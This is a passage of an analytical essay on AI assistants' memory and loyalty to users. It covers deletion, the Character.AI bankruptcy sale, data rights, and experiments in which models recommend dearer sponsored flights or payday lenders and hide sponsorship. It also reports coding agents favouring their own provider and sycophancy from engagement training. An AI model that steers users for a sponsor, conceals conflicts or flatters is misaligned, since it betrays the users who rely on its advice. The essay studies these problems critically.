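Reading the store may be an intrusion even though it leaves every entry intact. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, imagine that Otto moves the contents of his notebook online. If the entries are his beliefs, a company, hacker or government body with access can read part of his mind from anywhere. Palermos, in *Mind my extended mind*, points out that the contents of people's brains have traditionally been almost completely private. He argues that the information in integrated devices may be "mental data" that needs the same protection.

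Clowes and colleagues take from Palermos a rule they call *For My Eyes Only*, under which only the person whose mind such information extends may access it. The rule works badly for shared resources. A person might rely on a public database as Otto relies on his notebook, but the database is accurate partly because many people can check it. The rule is also hard to obey, because a provider would have to watch how each user relies on each record to learn which records are part of someone's mind, and watching would itself invade the user's privacy.

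A provider could avoid this problem by protecting the whole store equally. Nadia's rent limit and the note that she avoids conflict would then have the same protection, whether or not either is part of her mind. That seems the right policy, but it does not depend on the extended mind thesis. This supports another of Ruiz Rivera's conclusions, that the thesis cannot be a reliable basis for legal protections.

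Removing names from the data would not be enough to protect users. Clowes and colleagues describe an invented company, Mass Analytica, that anonymises its users' data as promised. It then uses the data to train one system to predict consumers' choices and another to predict which types of voter are open to influence. It tries to sway an election by influencing some of the same users.

### Deletion by mistake and silent rewriting

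Suppose a faulty update wipes Nadia's store in February. She loses a rent limit she no longer keeps in her head, her instruction to leave her employer out of job suggestions, and the task that would have drafted her resignation letter. The argument for extended assault covers only intentional harm, so it does not apply to this accident. The loss is most like an injury caused by carelessness if the store was part of her mind, or like a removal firm losing her boxes if it was a useful possession.

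Either way the provider has been negligent, and how badly it has wronged Nadia depends on how much she relied on the store. Carter and Palermos note that some people with dementia or brain damage use phones and online accounts in place of memory. Such a person would lose far more than Nadia. Both views also support a back-up as the remedy, although this creates another copy that can survive when a user wants something erased.

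Suppose instead that the provider deliberately changes the €1,100 limit to €1,400 without telling Nadia. The language of property fits this case badly because nothing is broken. Clowes and colleagues, following Carter, distinguish manipulation that adds a belief from manipulation that removes one. If she trusts the entry as Otto trusts his notebook, the change removes her belief that the limit is €1,100 and adds the belief that it is €1,400.

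But a ban on all unannounced changes would go too far. Clowes and colleagues imagine someone who relies on an app for facts about women's basketball. The maker finds and fixes a fault that produces wrong answers. The fix changes what the user believes without their consent, but the user would want it, and leaving the fault in place might be just as bad as tampering. Similarly, if a provider had recorded Nadia's limit as €1,400 by mistake, it should correct it to €1,100, the figure she gave.

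Clowes and colleagues doubt that notifying users would help, partly because a company must know who its users are to contact them. That concern doesn't apply to Nadia's provider, which already has her account and could list the changes there, as Gemini does. A list would not help a user who never opens it or who has forgotten the true figure. Keeping her original words beside the current entry would help more.

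Treating the store as part of Nadia's mind could even shift blame onto her. In another of Clowes and colleagues' examples, a recruiter called Janet relies on an AI system that turns out to be biased. If the system is a tool, responsibility seems to fall on its developer, but if it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions look like her own. By the same reasoning, Nadia would be to blame for signing a lease she can't afford after the provider changed her limit. It is simpler and fairer to say that the provider deceived her, which wrongs her whether or not the store is part of her mind.

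### Commands that hide an entry without erasing it

Suppose Nadia tells the assistant to forget her friend's divorce. The provider can either erase the record of it from the memory, M, or leave M alone and change the retrieval procedure, r, so that the record never reaches the model. Nadia would notice no difference, because the assistant stops mentioning the divorce in both cases.

ChatGPT's option to stop mentions of a topic works in the second way, since it leaves the source in place. Deleting a whole conversation can also leave its content in the store after the chat has gone from the user's screen. Rojas (2026) reported in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, citing OpenAI's help pages, that a memory summary built from a deleted chat can survive for another 30 days.

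Incomplete deletion from a store is easier to fix than incomplete forgetting by a trained model. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft study of models that seemed, on standard tests, to have lost specific information. The models could still be made to recall it when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that a model's knowledge is spread across its parameters, whereas saved memory usually sits in storage that the company can search. A provider can therefore find the entry about the divorce and delete it. It would also have to delete the transcript, or a system that builds its memory from past chats could write the entry again. Deleting both would not undo any training already done on the chat.

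Under the extended mind thesis, the entry stops counting as part of Nadia's mind once r stops returning it, because it is no longer directly available to her. Yet the provider can still read it, a court might order its disclosure, and a buyer could acquire it. A right that covered only extensions of her mind would stop protecting the entry just when she had asked for it to disappear. Data protection law does better, because it covers information about her whether or not she can use it.

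### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, including ones that pose as therapists and doctors. On 12 October 2026 the company that runs it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, a US procedure in which a company keeps operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wanted to sell all or nearly all of its assets, free of other parties' claims as far as the law allowed.

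The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia responded with nine conditions for handling user data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's 48-page model contract for bidders contained none of them. On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the initial bidder for the platform. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take on certain liabilities. Character.AI asked the court to keep its financial backer's identity confidential.

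The proposed sale contract depended on a court order to transfer users' chats without further consent, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). Character.AI's privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

On 23 November a larger coalition of 42 attorneys general filed an objection. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts were for sale, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile, internet address and other metadata, and with a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

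The coalition objected that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could sell the data on. Yet that policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". When consumer groups tested one of the service's therapist characters, it made a broader promise, which Jones (2026) quotes in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms and the initial bidder. They argued that any sale must exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, and include conditions to protect users.

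Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a much higher bid. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid's value at over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, names the owner of Smirks and Pangs as Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by a New York investment firm. Disney won certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property for $20 million. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. Character.ai expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

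Character.AI denies selling data to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data. This meets part of the coalition's demand, but the states' filing also covered chats that people wrote as minors, and some of those people are now adults. The exclusion may also miss children who gave a false age, and adults' conversations about suicide or illness will still be transferred. The buyer says it is committed to maintaining existing safety and privacy standards, but Character.AI announced no duty to honour deletion requests and no limit on resale.

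The argument for extended assault hardly applies to this sale, because the adults' chats would arrive intact. The property view is no more useful, since the company regards the chats as its own assets. The real complaints are that the company promised not to sell personal information, and that users have no say in who holds power over their chats next. A claim to mental privacy fits these complaints better, but the broken promise is enough to explain what is wrong with the sale.

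Keeping data out of a sale can also harm the user. If Nadia's provider failed and a court ordered it to delete her store, no buyer could read her data, but she would lose her plans and her rent limit. It would be better to let each user choose between a transfer, a copy to take away and deletion. Many people would never answer, so the court would still need a default. A user's consent to a sale also would not bind whoever bought the company later.

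### Why leaving is costly

A user who distrusts a new owner can move to another assistant, but loses what the old one has accumulated. *The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) calls this effect "Network Effect 2.0". An assistant with memory becomes more useful to a person as it gathers more about them, much as a telephone network becomes more useful to each customer as more people join it. The person therefore has a growing reason to stay.

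Brcic suggests that the value could even grow exponentially, because an assistant can draw conclusions from any combination of memories. With n entries there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but 2^n − n − 1 groups of two or more, so twenty entries make 190 pairs and over a million groups. Most of these combinations are useless, though, and the first few facts may well be worth more than the next hundred. Nadia's asthma and her rent limit together rule out a cheap but damp flat, but nothing follows from combining her asthma with her friend's divorce.

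Nobody has settled the matter by measurement. Brcic leaves switching costs to future research, which could measure lost productivity or the time a new assistant takes to perform as well as the old one. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, reports from experience that a new assistant usually needs a lot of input first. Some of the work of switching is also hard for users to foresee. If the system wrote most entries without being asked, Nadia can't list everything she would have to tell a new assistant.

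Import tools make it easier to move to a new provider. Gaertner describes Google's demonstration of its own tool, in which the old assistant produces a summary described in its text as "a durable synthesis" of one person's memories. Such a summary can carry over Nadia's diagnosis, her rent limit and her plan to leave in March, but it can easily lose the dates, her exact words and the difference between what she said and what the system concluded. The system's conclusion that she "avoids conflict" might then reach the new provider as a plain fact. If the summary mentioned the letter due on 1 March, that would not schedule the task in the new assistant.

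Importing a file of past chats would preserve more of Nadia's wording, but the new system would again select what to remember from it. Either way, the old provider keeps its copy until she deletes it. If she lives in the euro area, as her rent suggests, she can't use Google's tool.

### What data rights cover

Loomba and Leong argue that saved memories may be subject to the same legal duties as an ordinary database of personal information. They add that California's privacy law expressly counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so a company's conclusions about a user can be regulated like the user's own words. In Europe, whether those conclusions are covered depends on which GDPR right the user relies on.

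| Right | Does it reach inferred memories? | What it would not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes; Dash and colleagues' participants obtained entries that ChatGPT had written unasked | A copy is not always in a form that another assistant can use |
| Correction | Yes, if they are inaccurate | Nadia can easily show that a rent limit is wrong, but not that she doesn't avoid conflict |
| Deletion | Generally, with exceptions | Advice she has already acted on, and anything a model learned from her chats in training |
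| Portability | Only in part | The old provider keeps its copy, and the new one may ignore what it receives |

Portability is the right to receive one's data in a machine-readable form and take it to another company. The GDPR limits this right to data the person has "provided". Under European regulators' guidance, provided data includes what a service observes, such as a search history, but not what the company infers from it.

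This legal line depends on who supplied the information, not on who chose to save it. The system saved Nadia's asthma diagnosis unasked, but she has a good claim to take it with her because she supplied it. Her claim to the note about conflict is weak because the note is the company's interpretation. Most of the ChatGPT entries that Dash and colleagues studied stayed close to what users had said, so the right may cover most of a typical list of memories. Nadia might not miss the rest. She could use the right of access to see the note about conflict, then decide whether a new assistant should have it.

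### Memory held by the user

Some proposals would take the store away from the provider. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop organised with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud business, describes a design in which the user controls a single store and different assistants request information from it. One component checks what each assistant has permission to see, another selects the minimum information needed for the task, and a log records every access and change. The design keeps facts the user declared strictly separate from a model's inferences, and lets the user see and correct both.

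If Nadia asked a new assistant to find a flat, the store would release her rent limit and her asthma but not her divorce, and she could check the log to see what it had released. If she later changed assistants, the store would stay where it was. Her whole history would no longer be put up for sale if one assistant's provider failed.

Earlier attempts at such stores, often called personal data pods, attracted few users. Stanford HAI attributes this to the trouble of running one's own storage, the shortage of compatible services and the difficulty of setting permissions in ordinary language. Users also had to keep adding information themselves, but an assistant can now collect it from conversation. The workshop report also describes a commercial obstacle, since the companies best placed to build rich memories gain most from keeping them where they are. Brcic would therefore require providers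 to make memories portable, and proposes cryptographic techniques and protected hardware to keep a user's store private.

Moving the store would not remove every dependence on a company. Most memory systems still send personal information to an outside model for summarising and searching, so Stanford HAI would prefer to run that work on the user's own device. If another company hosted the store, that company could also go bankrupt. If Nadia kept it on her own laptop without a back-up, she could lose everything if the laptop were damaged.

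Revoking permission stops future access, but it doesn't erase what an assistant has already read. Once the new assistant has received Nadia's rent limit, its provider could keep a copy in its own store. The provider also controls the model that turns her limit into a list of flats, and may have its own reasons for preferring some of them.

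## Loyalty when the user's and the provider's interests conflict

Nadia asks her assistant to recommend a flat, and it finds two that suit her, on the same street, the same size and equally free of damp. One costs €950 a month. The other costs €1,090 and belongs to a letting agency that pays the assistant's provider €200 for every tenant the assistant sends. The assistant recommends the agency's flat. It has kept to her limit of €1,100 and told her nothing false, but she will pay €1,680 a year more than she needed to.

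The provider has a *conflict of interest* because it exercises judgment for the user while having a reason of its own to judge differently. Having such a conflict is not in itself disloyal. *Loyalty* means acting for the user's interests, within the task given, without putting one's own or anyone else's interests first. If the assistant had recommended the €950 flat, it would have been loyal despite the fee.

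Loyalty in this sense depends on what the assistant does, so we can judge it without deciding whether a language model has motives. A rough test is to imagine the same request and the same store, but no fee. If the assistant would then have recommended the cheaper flat, it put the fee ahead of Nadia's interests. An assistant that recommended the more expensive flat because it misread the price would be mistaken but not disloyal, since it would have made the same recommendation without the fee.

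### Obedience, helpfulness, honesty and neutrality

An obedient assistant does what the user says, even when the user has overlooked something. Nadia might tell her assistant to apply for a flat advertised at €1,040 a month without noticing that the contract adds €140 a month in charges. A loyal assistant would tell her about the charges first, and then apply if she still wanted it to. People who act for others have a similar legal duty. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the rule that an agent must reasonably infer what the person giving the instructions wants done.

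*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example of an agent that is helpful but not loyal. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The agent was helpful because it got the user the item at an acceptable price, but it cost the user an extra $25 to benefit someone else.

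It also matters whom the assistant helps. If the letting agency's software asks Nadia's assistant how much she could pay, answering would help the agency and weaken her bargaining position. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 models in situations where an agent represents one person while dealing with others. Some models refused selectively, while others refused too much. With a prompt designed to keep it loyal, a Claude Sonnet model still caused harm in 19.4% of cases. With both prompting and extra training, models leaked less only by refusing more. This is a problem because an assistant that told the agency nothing about Nadia could hardly arrange a viewing.

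An honest assistant can be openly disloyal. It might tell Nadia that the agency pays the provider and that the agency's flat costs €140 more than a similar one, but recommend that flat anyway. Steering can also be less obvious. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an accurate, balanced response can still direct the user towards an action that someone has paid for. For instance, the assistant could compare the two flats fairly and then offer to book a viewing of only the agency's.

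Nadia wants an assistant that takes her side. One that merely favours no landlord could list six flats in alphabetical order, including a damp one, and leave her to work out which would aggravate her asthma. Still, experiments with sponsored flights show that neutrality between sellers can be a very good way to serve the buyer.

The competing interest can be a moral cause rather than money. In another of Riedl and Desai's cases, an agent buys a phonograph from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, which fits the values in the agent's training. The user paid more for a cause they hadn't chosen, though many users might approve. A loyal agent would mention the seller's commitment and let the user decide.

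### The developer as a party to alignment

*Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act according to people's intentions and values. Discussions of it often concern a system that pursues a goal nobody wanted, or a user who wants help with something harmful. Nadia's case is different because her assistant did what the provider wanted, and she had only asked for a flat.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed an account in 2025 that covers her case. According to Lange's summary in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), they treat alignment as involving four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. They examine the relationship between each pair and identify several ways alignment can fail. In one of these, which they call Type 4 misalignment, an AI system advances the developer's interests at the user's expense. They observe that the usual descriptions of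 the alignment problem have tended to omit it.

The account changes what counts as a well-aligned assistant. If alignment meant only following the developer's intentions, an assistant that reliably sent tenants to the agency would count as well aligned. Better control over the model would make matters worse for Nadia, because the provider could steer her more precisely.

Lange adds that the developer still has duties to the user after correcting the assistant's behaviour at one moment. The developer can later change the assistant's personality, its memory or the measures that training rewards, none of which the user can inspect. Where one company trains the model and another runs the service, Lange assigns responsibility to the one that controls the decision. A housing website that wrote the instruction to favour the agency would therefore be responsible for it, even if it rented the model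 from another company.

### Why Nadia cannot simply check

Economists use the term *principal-agent problem* for the difficulty of getting an agent, who carries out a task, to act faithfully for the principal, who delegated it. Kolt applies the economic theory of this problem and the law of agency to AI systems that act for people.

Part of the problem is hidden information. Before delegating, the principal knows little about how well the agent will perform, and afterwards may still be unable to tell whether the agent did well. Nadia, for example, sees the flat her assistant recommended, but not which flats it passed over or why.

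Another part is discretion. A request to find a flat can't list every acceptable street, contract and landlord, so the assistant must decide the rest. More detailed instructions would reduce its freedom, but also much of the benefit of delegating. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that an agent could use delegated power for more purposes than the agent is permitted to. For example, an assistant that is free to rule out damp flats could also use that freedom to favour the agency.

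Divided loyalty makes the other two parts dangerous. Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, so even an agent with no self-interest may serve someone other than its user. An assistant may also delegate its work. If Nadia's assistant hands the search to a second program, it is unclear whether that program should report conflicts of interest to her or only to the assistant.

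The usual remedies are rewards and supervision. An employer can pay a salesperson a share of the profits, but money doesn't motivate an AI agent. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that programming an agent to care about its own resources would create the conflicts that the law tries to prevent. Kolt also argues that rewards often address the wrong problem, because AI agents tend to fail through incompetence rather than lack of motivation.

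That objection applies to paying or fining the software. The company that signed the referral deal responds to money, so penalties could still deter it if someone could detect the steering.

AI agents are hard to supervise because they work fast and in large numbers, the quality of their decisions may be hard to judge even afterwards, and people have limited ability to check systems designed to outperform them. Nadia could check the assistant's choice by comparing every available flat herself, but then she would no longer need the assistant. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that if companies can't ensure that such opaque systems act in good faith for users, that is a reason not to deploy them.

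Kolt's pessimism about supervision applies more to Nadia than to researchers. She sees one answer and can't know what it would have been without the fee, whereas researchers can give a model the same request hundreds of times, vary the sponsor, and measure how the answers change.

### Hidden instructions and the order of authority

A company that deploys a language model usually adds a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. The company can use these instructions to set the assistant's tone, limit it to certain subjects, or have it favour one of the company's partners.

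Riedl and Desai argue that secret instructions of the last kind can breach an agent's loyalty. A human agent sent to buy goods for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 may not keep the $1,000 difference. If a platform secretly instructs its AI agent to send a shopper to a more expensive seller in return for a commission, the platform makes a hidden profit that a human agent would have to give up.

Training can make an assistant more likely to put the provider's interests ahead of the user's, because developers teach models whose instructions take precedence. Riedl and Desai describe the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. It set out a "chain of command" in which the platform's instructions came first, then those of the developer building a product on the model, then the user's. In one of its examples, a seller's assistant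 declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers the seller's similar ones. Riedl and Desai accept that this assistant works for the seller, but they are concerned about an assistant that behaves the same way when it is offered to help people shop.

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should also give the most trust to Anthropic, then to *operators*, the businesses that build on Claude, and then to users. But this order isn't strict, and operators cannot remove some of the protections for users. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and it should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests.

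If a housing website told Claude to discuss only its partners' flats, these rules would entitle Nadia to be told that Claude couldn't help with other flats. The rules are less clear when the website lists every flat but asks Claude to favour those of its partners. That looks like an ordinary business instruction to the website, but like a betrayal to a user who thought the assistant was choosing on her behalf.

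### Advertising and the sponsored-flight experiment

Advertising has made these conflicts more pressing. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google introduced ads in AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, on desktop in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year. The search company Perplexity tried sponsored follow-up questions but has reportedly phased them out. Google does not currently use Gemini chats to show ads.

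*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test so far of what models do when a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's. The researchers gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. In the system prompt, they suggested but did not require that the model prioritise certain airlines that paid the company a commission. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and user type, and chose the sponsoring airlines at random each time.

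Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with a non-sponsoring airline, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative. In a third, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost.

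| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship after raising a sponsored alternative | Promoted the payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The ranges cover different types of user and levels of reasoning. No model did best on every measure. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the four to recommend the more expensive flight and almost never promoted the loans, but it nearly always failed to say that an alternative was sponsored. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed sponsorship most often but also recommended the sponsored flight most often. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights from any model, so checking for factual errors would have missed this behavior.

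They also built a simple mathematical model of the choice. Let c_s be the price of the sponsored flight, c_n the price of the other, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The user loses c/w by paying a price c, which means that the same price weighs less on a richer person. The company gains r × c_s, but only if it sells the sponsored flight. If P is the probability that the model recommends that flight, then:

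ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γ·r·c_s

The term α measures the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor, while β and γ measure how strongly it responds to the user's cost and the company's commission, respectively. Because the sponsored flight is more expensive, c_n − c_s is negative, so a model with a positive β recommends the sponsor less often, especially to poorer users. Wu and colleagues found that most models had a fairly high basic tendency to favour the sponsor and responded more consistently to the user's costs than to the commission.

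Some of this apparent concern for the user may be an attempt to secure a sale. When users could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues suggest the models inferred that these users were unlikely to buy it. When users couldn't afford either ticket and would have to go into debt to buy one, the rate rose to 31.5%. It should have fallen if the models were mainly protecting users' finances.

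Most models recommended the sponsor less often when the prompt told them to act solely for the customer. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it much more often under almost every loyalty instruction, often more than 90% of the time, even when told to put only the customer first.

### How much the experiment proves

The travel blog View from the Wing objects in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the experiment treats the cheapest flight as the best one, although a wealthy traveller might happily pay more for a better airline. It also argues that the models simply followed instructions, which is good for safety, and that the results don't show ChatGPT or Gemini steering anyone in real use.

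The objection about price may partly explain the difference between richer and poorer users. It doesn't explain the overall result, because the researchers chose the sponsors at random, so the sponsored airline was no more likely to be the better one.

The objection about instructions is right about products in real use, since the experiment shows what a company could get these models to do with a few words, not that any company has done it. But following instructions can't explain the payday loan recommendations. That prompt asked for a promotion only when it was necessary for the user's benefit, which a costly loan rarely is for someone already in financial trouble. Claude 4.5 Opus received the same prompt and almost never recommended a payday loan.

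The main finding held when Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials.

The exact percentages are less certain. Another language model judged the answers in both studies, and Maier and colleagues at first set the reply limit too low for some of their judge models. That error alone made a sponsored rate of about 65% appear as 4.7%.

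Maier and colleagues' most useful finding for users is that asking for a neutral comparison table first nearly eliminated recommendations of the sponsored flight. The open-weight models then recommended it only 1% of the time, and the OpenAI models never did. The request takes about thirty tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. The table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the more expensive flight hard to justify. Maier and colleagues did not expect price comparisons to solve the problem of harmful products, and they saw safety training as the only remedy for it.

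A sponsor can also sway a loyal assistant through a website the assistant uses. In *CAVEAT* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort shopped on a test website. It bought the best product every time until the site added sponsored places near the top of its search results, and 63.3% of the time afterwards. One inferior product went from no purchases in 60 attempts to 48 when the site moved it into a sponsored place. The assistant's provider had no part in this conflict. The agent failed through incompetence, by giving the shop's ranking too much weight, but this harmed the user as much as disloyalty would have.

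An assistant can steer a user before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) draws attention to the questions a shopping agent chooses to ask. If the letting agency offers only furnished flats, an assistant favours the agency by asking Nadia whether she would like to avoid buying furniture. The comparison table might then leave out the €950 flat because it is unfurnished.

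### Steering to the provider's own products

Even without a sponsor, a provider can have a conflict of interest if it sells something the user might buy. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) uses Amazon as its example. In April 2025 Amazon introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon combined it with other features in Alexa for Shopping, which uses a person's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy products.

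Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that this gives shoppers more choice and convenience, but Amazon also gains by keeping them in its app, collecting data on purchases from competitors, and recommending products from its advertising partners. They report that shoppers do not learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others, or whether its recommendations reflect the shopper's interests, Amazon's profit margins or its advertising deals. This shows that Amazon has a motive and an opportunity to steer shoppers, but not that it has done so.

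The evidence that assistants actually favor their own provider comes from programming. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports tests of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3. The researchers asked each agent to write software that needed to call an AI model, and let it choose the provider. Claude Code chose Anthropic more than 80% of the time, and Codex almost always chose OpenAI.

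The researchers then told each agent that the rival's software was faster and better documented, and supported this with invented figures. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's software 88% of the time. Its written reasoning included the suspicion that the figures were designed to push it towards OpenAI. The suspicion was correct, but it doesn't seem to have been the main reason for its choices. Claude Opus 4.6, used directly without the Claude Code product around it, chose Anthropic's software only 16% of the time under the same conditions, and 22% when it had a free choice.

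Free Systems attributes the difference to the product's instructions and tools, including a description of when to use Anthropic's software. The description didn't tell the model to prefer Anthropic, but it led the model to do so. A provider can therefore favour itself without instructing the model to do so, and perhaps without intending to. Testing the model without these instructions and tools would also give the wrong impression of the product people use.

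The bias did not extend to grading, where neither agent gave meaningfully higher marks to code that the researchers had labelled as its own company's work. Choosing Anthropic's software also isn't always disloyal, because someone who has chosen Claude Code may find a single supplier convenient. It is disloyal when the user would be better off with the alternative and never hears of it.

### Training for engagement

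A provider can also profit from the user's time and continued subscription. Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Lange argues that a conflict of loyalty can arise when measures of engagement, retention or satisfaction influence this training.

One known result is *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Lange cites research that found it systematically in assistants trained this way. He also cites a separate argument that maximising engagement gives a system an incentive to change what users want so that they are easier to satisfy.

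If Nadia asks whether her plan to leave in March is sensible, she may rate the assistant higher for praising her courage than for asking about her savings. She may also come back more often if it ends each answer by raising another worry. No one is paying for a particular recommendation in either case, so removing sponsors or labeling sponsored content would not help her.

Satisfaction is still reasonable to measure, because people often like an assistant that has served them well. In discussing advertising, Wu and colleagues make the related point that a company depends on users' good experiences and has to weigh short-term income against losing them. This restrains a provider mainly where users can notice the harm. Nadia would notice an assistant that wasted her time every day, but she probably wouldn't notice one that was slightly too encouraging about a decision she was already inclined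 to make.

Lange holds that a developer can fail in its obligations even if no user is harmed. On that view, a provider that trained its assistant to prolong conversations would wrong Nadia even if she enjoyed every one, because it would have let its own income shape advice she relied on. That matters more to this argument than the evidence that such training exists and affects users.

### What memory adds to the referral fee

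Wu and colleagues did not test assistants with memory, which they list as a subject for future research, but their results suggest why memory matters. The models in their experiment inferred how well off a user was from details in a single request, such as an occupation, whereas Nadia's assistant has fourteen months of such details. The models recommended the sponsored flight to privileged users 64% of the time, compared with 49% for disadvantaged users.

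The assistant also knows from the store that Nadia will accept a rent of €1,100, so it can present a flat at €1,090 as meeting her requirements. If a stranger asked for a reasonably priced flat, it would have to guess how far above €950 it could go before the person refused. Nadia gave the number to protect herself from high rents, but the provider can now use it to see how much she can be persuaded to pay. If the provider also passed it to the agency, the agency could raise the rent to match. Kolt notes that the law forbids human agents to use a principal's confidential information for their own or a third party's purposes.

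The assistant can also use Nadia's plans to time its advice. Since it has a record that she intends to leave her job in March, it might advise her to sign a lease in February, while she can still show a landlord her payslips. This is sensible advice, and it also brings the provider its €200 sooner. Nadia couldn't tell from the advice whether the assistant gave it for her benefit or the provider's.

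Knowing more about Nadia can also make the assistant more loyal. It can rule out damp flats only because it has her diagnosis, and on average the models in the flight experiment steered poorer users less. The assistant can use the same memory entry for her benefit or the provider's, so deleting her rent limit would protect her from one kind of steering but also give her worse recommendations.

Memory also allows a paid recommendation to influence the assistant's advice after the payments end. Suppose Nadia views the agency's flat on the assistant's advice and says she likes it. At the end of the session, the update procedure U may record that she prefers flats from this agency. Months later, after the referral deal has ended, she asks about flats for her sister. The retrieval procedure r returns that entry, and the assistant recommends the agency again.

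The simple test of loyalty, checking whether the assistant's answer would change without the fee, now gives the wrong result. The fee has already ended, and the assistant is faithfully following what its memory records as her preference. A proper test would compare its answer with the one it would have given if the deal had never existed, but that requires the memory it would have held in that case, which nobody has. A provider could make the influence easier to trace by marking each memory entry that resulted from a paid recommendation.

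Nadia could protect herself by saving a standing instruction in the assistant's memory to show her a neutral table of all suitable flats before recommending one. Maier and colleagues tested this request only within single conversations, so it is unknown whether it would work as well as a saved instruction. It would also help only while she makes the final choice herself. If she lets the assistant pay a deposit on the best flat it can find, it may commit her to the agency before she has read the table.

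## What the assistant owes to other people

An assistant can be completely loyal to its user and still wrong someone else. Suppose the divorce will force Nadia's friend to give up a flat, and the friend's landlord doesn't know yet. Nadia's assistant could write to the landlord and ask for the flat before anyone advertises it. This would serve Nadia well, and no sponsor would have influenced the choice, but it would reveal the friend's secret to the landlord.

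### People who never agreed to be in the store

European data protection law gives the friend rights over the transcript because it contains information about them. But to honour a deletion request, the provider would have to search its users' chats for someone Nadia may have called only "my friend". That search would invade the privacy of everyone whose chats it covered.

In practice the friend depends on Nadia to delete the chat, and some of its content may survive even then. For *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Jarin, Le and Markopoulou set up accounts for invented people on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. Deleting all the memory in an account greatly reduced the personal details the assistant later revealed, but all five assistants still revealed some.

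### Contextual integrity

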